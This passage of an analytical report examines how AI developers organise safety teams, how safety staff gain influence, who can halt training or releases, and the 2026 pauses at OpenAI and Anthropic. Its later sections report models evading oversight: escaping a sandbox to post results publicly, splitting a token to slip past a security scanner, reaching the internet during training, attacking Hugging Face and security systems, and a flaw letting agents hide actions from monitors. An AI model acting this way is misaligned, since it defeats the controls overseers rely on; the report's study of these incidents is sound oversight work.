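| February 2024 | Google DeepMind | Created an AI Safety and Alignment organisation from existing and new teams | To work on the safety of both current models and AGI |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolved Superalignment | To make its work part of broader research |
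| May 2024 | Anthropic | Created a new alignment team under Leike | To continue research on supervising more capable models |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | Created Mission Alignment | To promote the company's mission |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolved AGI Readiness | — |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI | Dissolved Mission Alignment | — |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety | Faster training and releases had increased the demands on safety staff |
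| Late July 2026 | OpenAI | Divided the Preparedness team's work by subject | To integrate safety more deeply with model development |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | — |

The dissolutions differ in importance. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the wider world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left because he thought his research would have more impact outside the company, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a critical history on a personal blog.

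OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had only seven employees, and moved them to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* calls the team Superalignment's apparent successor. But TechCrunch, as quoted by Ftrain, said the team's purpose was to communicate the company's mission to the public and to employees. If TechCrunch is right, counting the team's closure as the loss of another alignment research team is misleading.

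Preparedness matters more, because it tested models for catastrophic dangers before release. OpenAI set it up under Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, and moved him to another research job the following year, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. A later head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down and became what he called an intern on a healthcare team. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* also quotes a spokesperson saying that OpenAI had consolidated safety governance under a committee, the Safety Advisory Group. The next head, Dylan Scandinaro, arrived from Anthropic in February 2026. So many changes of leader would make it hard for any team to build lasting support among colleagues.

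The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 in what the company called a "streamlining process" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI denied this, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the team still existed and that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

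Both sides agree that senior staff now divide the work by subject, but they disagree about whether those staff still form a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro also stayed at OpenAI and now works mainly on self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

OpenAI's wider reorganisation started before the company disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the software company Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that by 10 July Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left at the same time. The attack therefore cannot explain why OpenAI started merging safety with research, though it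 could have influenced what the company did with Preparedness just after the disclosure.

OpenAI also cut back in areas other than safety. The teams behind its video and image generators had limited resources, according to Dataconomy, and the company wound down several projects unrelated to language models. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the heads of safety and ethics were among many people who left, including the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. Hostility to safety is therefore a less convincing explanation for all the exits than a shift of people and compute towards the company's main language models before it sold shares to the public.

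Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. They allege that the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

### Separate teams or safety staff in every team?

Companies often defend these changes by arguing that safety staff do better work beside the people who build the models. Brockman said that OpenAI's reorganisation would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Microsoft and Meta made similar arguments three years earlier.

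The argument has some force. A safety specialist who attends a product team's weekly meetings can object to a design before anyone has built it, while it is still easy to change. A separate team may see the design only a few days before release. Under Hickson's theory of power, the specialist in the product team would also have more influence, because people are more likely to listen to a colleague they need to finish their work.

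Splitting up a team can also hide dangers that span more than one of its subjects. Constantin objected that under the new arrangement for Preparedness, no single team had the whole picture any more. A model might be fairly good at both breaking into networks and rewriting its own training code, and the leader for each subject might find the result acceptable. Someone who saw both results might worry that the model could break into a network and then improve itself there. Jain could compare the results at OpenAI if she has enough time and staff.

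A greater difficulty is that a product manager may control the pay, workload and compute of the safety specialists on the team. The Columbia investigators criticised this arrangement at NASA, where the shuttle programme paid for its own safety checks. Journalists write about it when a company dissolves a safety team, but a manager can gradually turn a safety specialist's job into ordinary product work without anyone outside noticing, because the organisation chart stays the same.

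A separate team does not solve the problem if it lacks its own resources. OpenAI's Superalignment team had two prominent leaders and a public promise, but it still had to ask the company's research managers for compute every quarter. The Columbia investigators wanted a separate office and separate funding, and OpenAI's team lacked the separate funding.

The better arrangement probably depends on the work. People who build filters or test a forthcoming product gain a lot from sitting with its engineers, and the product manager needs their work to launch. Researchers who study models that may exist in three years don't contribute to a launch, so a product manager has little reason to give them chips. It is therefore more important for these researchers to have a separate budget than a separate office.

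Companies could also place safety specialists in product teams while a central safety leader sets their pay and controls their compute. The reorganisations in the table cannot show whether this would work, because the companies have not published how many decisions safety staff changed before and after each reorganisation.

### Gains, and the shares that companies report

In an August 2026 interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Altman said OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and to new systems for monitoring its models. Unreleased models had shown signs of misalignment, and the company had paused some training while it added safeguards. OpenAI needed the monitoring systems, among other things, before it could continue, which fits the prediction that teams do better when others cannot proceed without them. Alignment research also gained compute, so a serious scare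 may help work that is further from a release too. Altman did not say how much compute was shifted, which is a significant omission after the 2023 pledge.

Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the same month is easier to measure. It was a real sacrifice, because it took them off work that brings in customers. But those three fields include work unrelated to AI safety. For example, an engineer who keeps a service from crashing is doing reliability work even if the model behind it is harmless. The transfer mainly strengthened the teams that protect Anthropic's systems and its users' data, and it is weak evidence of the standing of its alignment researchers.

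Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge, because it is a share of research compute in one week, while OpenAI pledged a share of all the compute it had secured by July 2023.

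The gap is much smaller after a rough conversion to shares of total compute. If we assume that research and development used half of Anthropic's compute, safety work would have received 3 per cent of the total. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled annually, a fifth of its July 2023 capacity would be 2.5 per cent of its total in the year from July 2026. On its most generous reading, OpenAI's promise might therefore have given safety work about the same share as Anthropic now reports. A safety team's compute can also grow while its share falls. If a company's compute quadruples and the team's share halves, the team has twice as much compute as before.

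Estimates of staff are less certain. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* puts the four companies' total staff at more than 11,000, so about 3.4 per cent work full time on safety.

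Glass.ai counted generously in some ways by including temporary fellows, people with generic job titles and people who report software flaws for rewards. It probably still missed some safety staff, because public data shows only roughly who works on what. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said that the estimates were too low but declined to provide their own, and xAI did not respond. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 for its safety staff "materially understates" the number, because safety work takes place across all its key teams. If so, outsiders cannot check whether the number is rising or falling.

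Better checks may be possible for compute. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says Anthropic plans to host independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal data so they can monitor figures such as the allocation of compute. They could then examine which projects Anthropic counts as safety work and whether the 6 per cent was typical of other weeks.

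## How do safety staff persuade colleagues who can ignore them?

Extra compute lets a safety team run more experiments, but nobody has to act on the results. Most safety staff can only advise, and the colleagues they advise have their own deadlines and targets. Researchers have studied this problem mainly among the ethics or "responsible AI" staff of large technology companies, who work on problems such as racial bias in algorithms.

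There seems to be no comparable interview or field study of safety staff at frontier developers, even from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work covers other subjects. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses pilots in which independent assessors reviewed how Anthropic and OpenAI use AI internally. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reports interviews with people who build AI into their own software.

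### What ethics staff say about their work

Most of the evidence comes from three studies. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed "ethics owners", the people responsible for ethics across a company's teams. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, asked practitioners what helps and hinders them. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, examined how ethics staff win support without authority.

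| Study | Interviews | Other evidence | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17, published in 2019 | Fieldwork, including meetings of ethics owners, and documents | Staff of companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, in late 2019 | A workshop with 13 small groups at a machine-learning conference | Practitioners from 19 organisations, 21 of them based in the United States |
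| Ali and colleagues | 25, published in 2023 | About 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022 | Mainly current and former responsible-AI staff, plus four people in other machine-learning jobs |

None of these samples is representative. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The studies also rely heavily on staff describing their own work, so they are better evidence of the obstacles staff face than of how often staff overcome them.

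Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product teams were mostly friendly and willing to help until a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, so they could agree with a concern and still do nothing about it. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when changes were expensive. Staff who joined a project at the design stage had better experiences.

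The researchers call the gap between a company's stated policy and what happens to its products "decoupling". One director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, even though academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Ethics staff had no authority, so they had to use alliances and persuasion to get colleagues to adopt new practices. Ali and colleagues call such people "ethics entrepreneurs". Dave, one of these staff, found out whose opinion counted most in a product team and made sure that person was there when he presented his results. Another, Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told engineers, "I'm here to help you make a better product". Some practitioners whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed argued that repairs cost less before a launch than after. Others asked in meetings what would happen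 if journalists found out.

These tactics work best when safety also serves the product. Kate's approach would help with a flaw that annoys customers, but would be much less useful for a filter that slows the product and protects people who will never use it. Metcalf and colleagues worried that ethics owners would limit themselves to what the market allowed. A senior research manager told them that people would not use a process that was "a massive roadblock that adds no value".

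Product metrics make the problem worse because companies reward teams for revenue, new users or time spent on a service, and ethics staff rarely have a comparable metric. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that harmful activity would hurt the company more than slowing the platform down would. He never saw evidence that strong. Columbia's engineers faced a similar burden of proof when they asked for photographs of the shuttle.

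A metric does not remove the difficulty of persuading colleagues. When one ethics worker offered engineers a toolkit for measuring fairness, the engineers asked whether the pass mark was 80 or 85 per cent. Often there was no good answer. Someone once advised Dave to get the chief executive to adopt a fairness goal as one of the company's main metrics, saying this would change everything.

### Influence through tools

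A safety team has less persuading to do if colleagues already use something it has made. *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) compares the risk managers of two British banks, which it calls Saxon and Anglo. The two groups had equal influence on paper, but Saxon's did critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's went largely unnoticed outside its areas of expertise. A longer academic paper by the same researchers, *How do risk managers become influential?* (2014), draws on five years of study at two banks and gives a central role to "toolmaking", which means adopting, introducing and reshaping tools that managers use.

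Saxon's risk managers looked for important problems across the bank and built tools to deal with them, such as a quarterly risk report. They included what business managers knew and made sure everyone could understand the findings. But they kept control of how the tools worked and how the bank introduced them.

Saxon's managers became influential while making their results easy for colleagues to read, which suggests that control over a tool's design matters more than secrecy about its results. Hickson's theory that power comes from being hard to replace might seem to imply that experts should make their results difficult to read, so that colleagues always need an interpreter. Saxon's managers did still have to keep improving their tools, because a company can manage without the inventors of a test that anyone can run and that never changes.

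A comparison of two banks cannot show that toolmaking caused the difference. Colleagues may also be more willing to use reports from a group they already respect. Mikes and colleagues found that Anglo's managers were strong in some of the same skills, so a useful tool may achieve little without the ability to spot problems and explain results.

### One evaluation, from research to release

This invented example shows how toolmaking might work for a dangerous-capability evaluation. Two researchers at an AI company want to know whether a model could help an untrained person fix failed experiments with a dangerous virus. They write 100 test problems. Specialists solve 50 of them, and the company's current model solves 20.

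For now, the work is a research project. The researchers have learned something that nobody else in the company knows, and they can choose what to study next. But nobody has to respond to their findings, so managers may praise a paper that the product team never reads.

The researchers then automate the test, and engineers run it on every new model. The next two models solve 31 and 42 problems. Using these results, the team can warn that the following model may match the specialists and ask for a filter months before launch, while the design is still easy to change.

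Repeating the same test also has risks. Engineers may tune models to do well or badly on its particular problems. Later models may solve nearly all 100, and then the score will no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. The researchers may also be too busy running the old test to write a harder one.

A score that rises slowly can also start to seem normal. Metcalf and colleagues drew a similar warning from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's research on the Challenger accident. She found that NASA's engineers and managers developed and followed risk procedures in good faith, but still came to treat repeated signs of danger as acceptable.

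Next, the company includes the score in each model's system card, which gives the team an audience outside the company. Safety institutes and journalists may notice if the section disappears, so managers would find it embarrassing to drop the test. This could be valuable protection for the test, since the practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed said fear of bad publicity was one of the most common reasons their organisations acted.

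But the section can easily become a formality if staff copy the same reassuring paragraphs into every card and change only the numbers. An engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that sometimes "the appearance of effort matters more than results". In this example, staff would make the section useful by explaining what the company did differently because the score had risen from 31 to 42.

Finally, the company makes the test a condition of release. If a model solves 50 or more problems, the company must add a filter before launching it. The product manager now has a reason to want a low score and also needs the safety team to finish the job, which puts the team in the central position that Hickson's theory associates with power.

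Suppose the next model solves 46 problems with ten minutes for each and 58 with an hour. The time limit then determines whether the company has to build a filter. If the product manager sets that limit, the test could be a formality even though engineers run it faithfully before every launch. Saxon's example suggests that the safety team should ask for the product manager's views on the test but keep control of its design. The team also needs protection against managers who raise the threshold or grant waivers, as NASA did for most of the shuttle's critical items.

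Even when a company sets a condition for release, an executive may still make the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, under which the chief executive or a delegate decides, "informed by" the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. A test can therefore force a discussion, but it doesn't determine what the executive decides.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes that the decision-maker write a "Personal Understanding Statement" explaining why they understood the risks well enough to decide. This would make it harder to approve a result without scrutiny. So far, a team of four has tried the method on a fictional robotics company. A chief executive close to a launch might sign a statement that someone else had drafted, in which case the statement would be another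 formality.

### Sponsors, reorganisations and the cost of objecting

A test result is more likely to change a decision if a senior person will argue for it. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when an ethical problem might delay a launch. Several practitioners interviewed by Rakova and colleagues thought their own seniority was why coworkers listened to them. Others relied on networks of people who trusted them.

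A sympathetic executive can find money for a team and present its results at meetings its members don't attend. The team may lose both kinds of help if that executive leaves or falls out with the chief executive, as perhaps happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team when it lost Ilya Sutskever. Running a regular test gives a team some protection, because the test can stay in the release schedule after the executive leaves, but that protection won't last long if the new executive thinks the test is a waste of time.

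Reorganisations can destroy working relationships even when everyone keeps their job. The intern at the engagement company had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects earlier staff had tried. Ali and colleagues argue that frequent reorganisations are especially hard on people who work through personal contacts. An adviser may spend a year learning which engineer will take a warning seriously, then have to start again with a different team.

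The same reliance on individuals makes it personally risky to object. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at one company, left because he expected to be the one to discover a problem just before launch and have to blow the whistle. He had no protection, and he thought companies were putting such decisions on people too junior to make them. Interviewees also told Ali and colleagues that people from marginalised backgrounds were more likely to face this pressure. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines.

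In the study by Rakova and colleagues, 11 of the 26 interviewees worked on responsible AI unpaid, in their own time, and volunteers had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews. A few described stress, and some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020, though the study does not establish that the work caused them to leave.

If each objection puts a career at risk, sensible employees will save their objections for the worst cases, and managers will hear about fewer problems. Participants in Rakova and colleagues' workshop wanted individuals and committees to be able to veto an AI system, with protection for whistleblowers. They were self-selected and had a strong interest in responsible AI, so their support for a veto is unsurprising. A release condition offers more modest help. If a score of 58 automatically triggers a review, no junior researcher has to decide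 alone whether to challenge the head of product.

### Do the findings apply to catastrophic risk?

The findings on launch deadlines and reorganisations probably apply to frontier developers, because they concern how technology companies build products, whatever danger the staff are worried about. OpenAI's repeated changes to its safety teams look similar to the reorganisations in those findings. The findings should apply most directly to staff who test and filter forthcoming models, and less to alignment researchers who study future systems.

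The findings on metrics apply less well to dangerous-capability testers, who often have a score and a threshold in the company's safety framework. Many ethics staff would have envied that, but developers published the first of these frameworks only after all three interview studies had come out. Still, a count of 58 solved virus problems doesn't establish the probability of an attack, so a product manager who wants to launch can accept the score and dispute what it means.

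Safety staff may find it harder than ethics staff to prove their case, because ethics staff can often point to people a product has already harmed, while safety staff have to prevent a catastrophe before it has any victims. But some leaders of frontier developers say publicly that they fear catastrophic risks, so their safety staff may not have to explain why the subject matters. Near misses can also help, as when OpenAI moved compute to alignment and monitoring after its unreleased models misbehaved.

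Company size could also change the result. The companies Ali and colleagues studied had from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees, while the four developers in Glass.ai's count had just over 11,000 in total. In a smaller company, a researcher may be able to take a worrying result straight to the chief executive, which removes some obstacles but makes the researcher's relationship with the chief executive more important.

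The finding that objecting carries personal risk is the hardest to apply to safety researchers. A leading alignment researcher can probably find another job more easily than a junior ethics worker. Jan Leike, for example, found one within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Less prominent researchers may have fewer options. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026. Whatever its reasons, colleagues who believe the researchers' account may become more reluctant to object.

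## Who inside an AI company can stop a training run or a release?

A bad test result stops a model only if someone with the authority to stop it acts on the result. At OpenAI that person is the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also leave most of these decisions to senior managers, but the companies differ in who advises those managers and who can overrule them.

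### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two capability levels for each. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

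A proposed release goes through four steps:

1. Testers run automated evaluations on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and put the results in a Capabilities Report. Staff also describe the planned protections, and the danger that would remain, in a Safeguards Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones or a more limited release.
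3. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to go ahead, and accepts any remaining risk.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand more information. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership also controls the money for tests and safeguards, much as the shuttle programme did at NASA.

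OpenAI promises to record the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for some highly sensitive details. An executive who overrules the group might therefore have to defend the decision to researchers who could easily find jobs elsewhere.

The board committee is more independent. In September 2024 OpenAI gave it authority to delay launches over safety concerns, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, places the committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business.

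The committee's position also rests on terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed the restructuring, counts 20 concessions. It considers the most important to be that directors must weigh only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The terms also let the committee require more safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release.

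The committee's decision rights are real because its members do not owe their positions to the managers they oversee. But the directors still depend on those managers for most of what they know about a model. They can reverse a bad decision only if they hear about it in time, and their duty to ignore profit doesn't help them judge whether a safeguard works.

OpenAI's strongest promise to stop applies at the Critical level. For each of the three dangers, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, and the published framework gives examples only for the High level. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

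Another clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. An executive who wants to launch can therefore cite the clause to argue for looser requirements, but not for dropping them entirely.

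### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the policy's 2025 edition, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in Anthropic and can choose a majority of the company's directors.

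The Trust's power is therefore mostly indirect. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. The commenter also argued that the board could already dismiss a chief executive for the public's sake, even at great cost to shareholders, and win in court if it had properly considered shareholders' interests. If that is right, the bigger doubt is whether directors would use the legal power they already have.

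Anthropic's original 2023 policy matched levels of model capability with required safeguards. Anthropic wrote then that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models improved faster than it could make them safe. By 2025, the company could also respond with interim measures to reduce the risk while it finished the required safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, withdrew the general promise to pause for lack of adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would now pause for that reason only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the edition in force from 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments relating to competitors.

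The new policy requires Anthropic to explain its decisions in Risk Reports. These cover both the overall danger and the marginal risk, the danger Anthropic's model adds to what other companies' models already create. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust must both approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk.

Suppose Anthropic's testers find that a new model needs a safeguard that will take four months to build, while two rivals already sell similar models without it. Under the old policy, the testers could point to the missing safeguard and ask for a pause or a stopgap. Executives can now reply, under the new policy, that the model adds little to a danger that already exists. The testers then also have to argue about the rivals' models, which they probably know much less about than their own.

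Anthropic's supporters can answer that a careful company achieves little by pausing alone if a careless one takes its place. The new policy also gives two bodies above the company's managers a vote they did not have before. GovAI points out that Anthropic can use a Risk Report to say that the whole industry's risk is too high, even when it goes ahead itself. But a vote on whether to proceed is a weaker protection than a rule against proceeding, particularly for staff who have no part in the decision.

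People still disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Some participants in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought the idea behind such policies had always depended on government action and allowed for escape clauses. Another replied that a promise to delay "if needed" would be odd if it meant delaying only when others did too. Staff who joined Anthropic because of the 2023 policy could reasonably have understood it as a promise to stop even if other companies didn't.

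### Google DeepMind and Meta

When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, a response plan goes for approval to bodies "such as" DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust & Compliance Council, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Approving plans gives a council more power than advising on them would, but the wording doesn't specify which council must approve a particular plan, and the plan need not involve stopping a training run or release.

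Meta set out plainer rules in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. The company said it would not release a model at its High threshold until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a model at its Critical threshold. Both rules still depend on the judgement of senior managers, who decide whether a model has reached either threshold.

### Two tests before 2026

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the decision last. Four of the six directors removed him on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and to colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their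 seats.

The directors had not tried to stop a model. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board, attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. These accounts can both be true, since that information may have been part of the reason the board lost trust in him.

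The episode is strong evidence that a board cannot rely on its legal powers if the staff and the main investor prefer the chief executive. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a board delayed one release by a month and published the test results that worried it. Employees who would leave with a popular chief executive might well accept such a delay.

The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's staff had to fit the catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into about a week. Leaders had already set the launch date, and the company sent out party invitations before the tests were finished. An unnamed member of the testing team told the newspaper that the team had been able to complete the tests in a week, but that this was not a good way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners and acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

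Nobody stopped the release of GPT-4o, and it is not public whether anyone formally asked for a delay. Leaders may not have needed to overrule anyone, because a fixed date made a delay difficult before the testers had results to support one. The 2025 framework partly addressed this by relying more on automated tests that OpenAI can run quickly before its increasingly frequent releases. This makes it easier to finish testing on time but does not give the testers control over the release date.

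### The stops of 2026

Companies stopped work on safety grounds several times in 2026. "Not public" in the table means that the company has not disclosed the information.

| What stopped | Trigger | Who asked, and who decided | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | The model evaded restrictions | Not public | Not public; limited access had resumed some weeks before 20 July | Not public |
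| OpenAI: training of its latest models, July and August | The attack on Hugging Face; later, a possible Critical rating | Not public | Two weeks for most of the training; until 28 August for the largest run | "Great cost and delays", without a figure |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, September | A model in training reached the internet | Not public | 11 days | Not public |
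| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Not public; the head of safety systems gave the reasons | No new date | A launch planned for October |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations | Followed tests in which its models breached real organisations | Not public | Several weeks | Not public |

The third column matters most for judging influence. Each company has explained why it stopped, but not who first wanted to stop, who objected or who made the final decision. Safety staff may have asked for every stop and met resistance from executives each time, or the executives may have acted before anyone asked.

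#### A model that kept trying

OpenAI built a model to work on hard problems for long periods without supervision, and let some staff use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an exercise where the model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on a public website. In another exercise, it split a password-like token into two pieces to get past a security scanner.

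Existing tests had not caught this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of checking one action at a time. When it replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access.

The stop affected only a small group of users inside the company, which must have made it easier to agree to. It started with people watching the model in use. Under the Preparedness Framework, a powerful agent that OpenAI deploys only internally can still need a full review, but the company's account does not mention the Safety Advisory Group.

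#### The August pauses

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then examined each kind of work separately and restarted it when they thought it was safe. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI described the measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

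OpenAI's staff applied the written threshold on the night of 6 August, when they concluded that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that had not taken part in the attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced stricter security and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Other work on the model continued.

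Whether this met the promise to halt development depends on how one reads the framework. OpenAI had specified new controls and stopped whatever fell short of them, which is a plausible way to comply. But the framework did not constrain the company much, because OpenAI chose the controls after the model had reached the threshold. On 18 August it was still planning to revise the framework, though it had expected to finish such an update before it had a Critical model.

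The pauses still disrupted OpenAI's work, mostly its capability research, with little direct effect on customers. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when it had put new security requirements in place, and some smaller experiments for longer. Its new monitoring also used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models did. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

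Some safety research stopped too, because it used the same computers. OpenAI said it would move safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first. Going first was a gain for those researchers, who normally had to compete for computing power.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and decided that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The release came 27 days after OpenAI first announced the possible Critical rating.

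The decision also depended on which tests counted. OpenAI gave models impossible or very difficult hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of the tests that imitated the original benchmark, and Astra never did. But UK AISI found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. These findings are compatible because a model may stay within one kind of boundary and not another. A safety group that saw only the first result would have had little reason to object.

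#### The September pause

On 20 September another research model at OpenAI got past a restriction during training and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models.

OpenAI had recently set a time limit for responding to the most serious alerts. The monitoring system contacts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as the Columbia investigators wanted. If the September alert was one of these, the teams missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI has not said whether the teams disagreed, noticed the alert late or had trouble shutting down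 the run.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, and the company fixed the flaws. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

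The public learned of this on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had restarted. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses during a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the faults affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this. OpenAI therefore decided for itself when it was safe to resume, as it had in August.

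#### The release that OpenAI gave up

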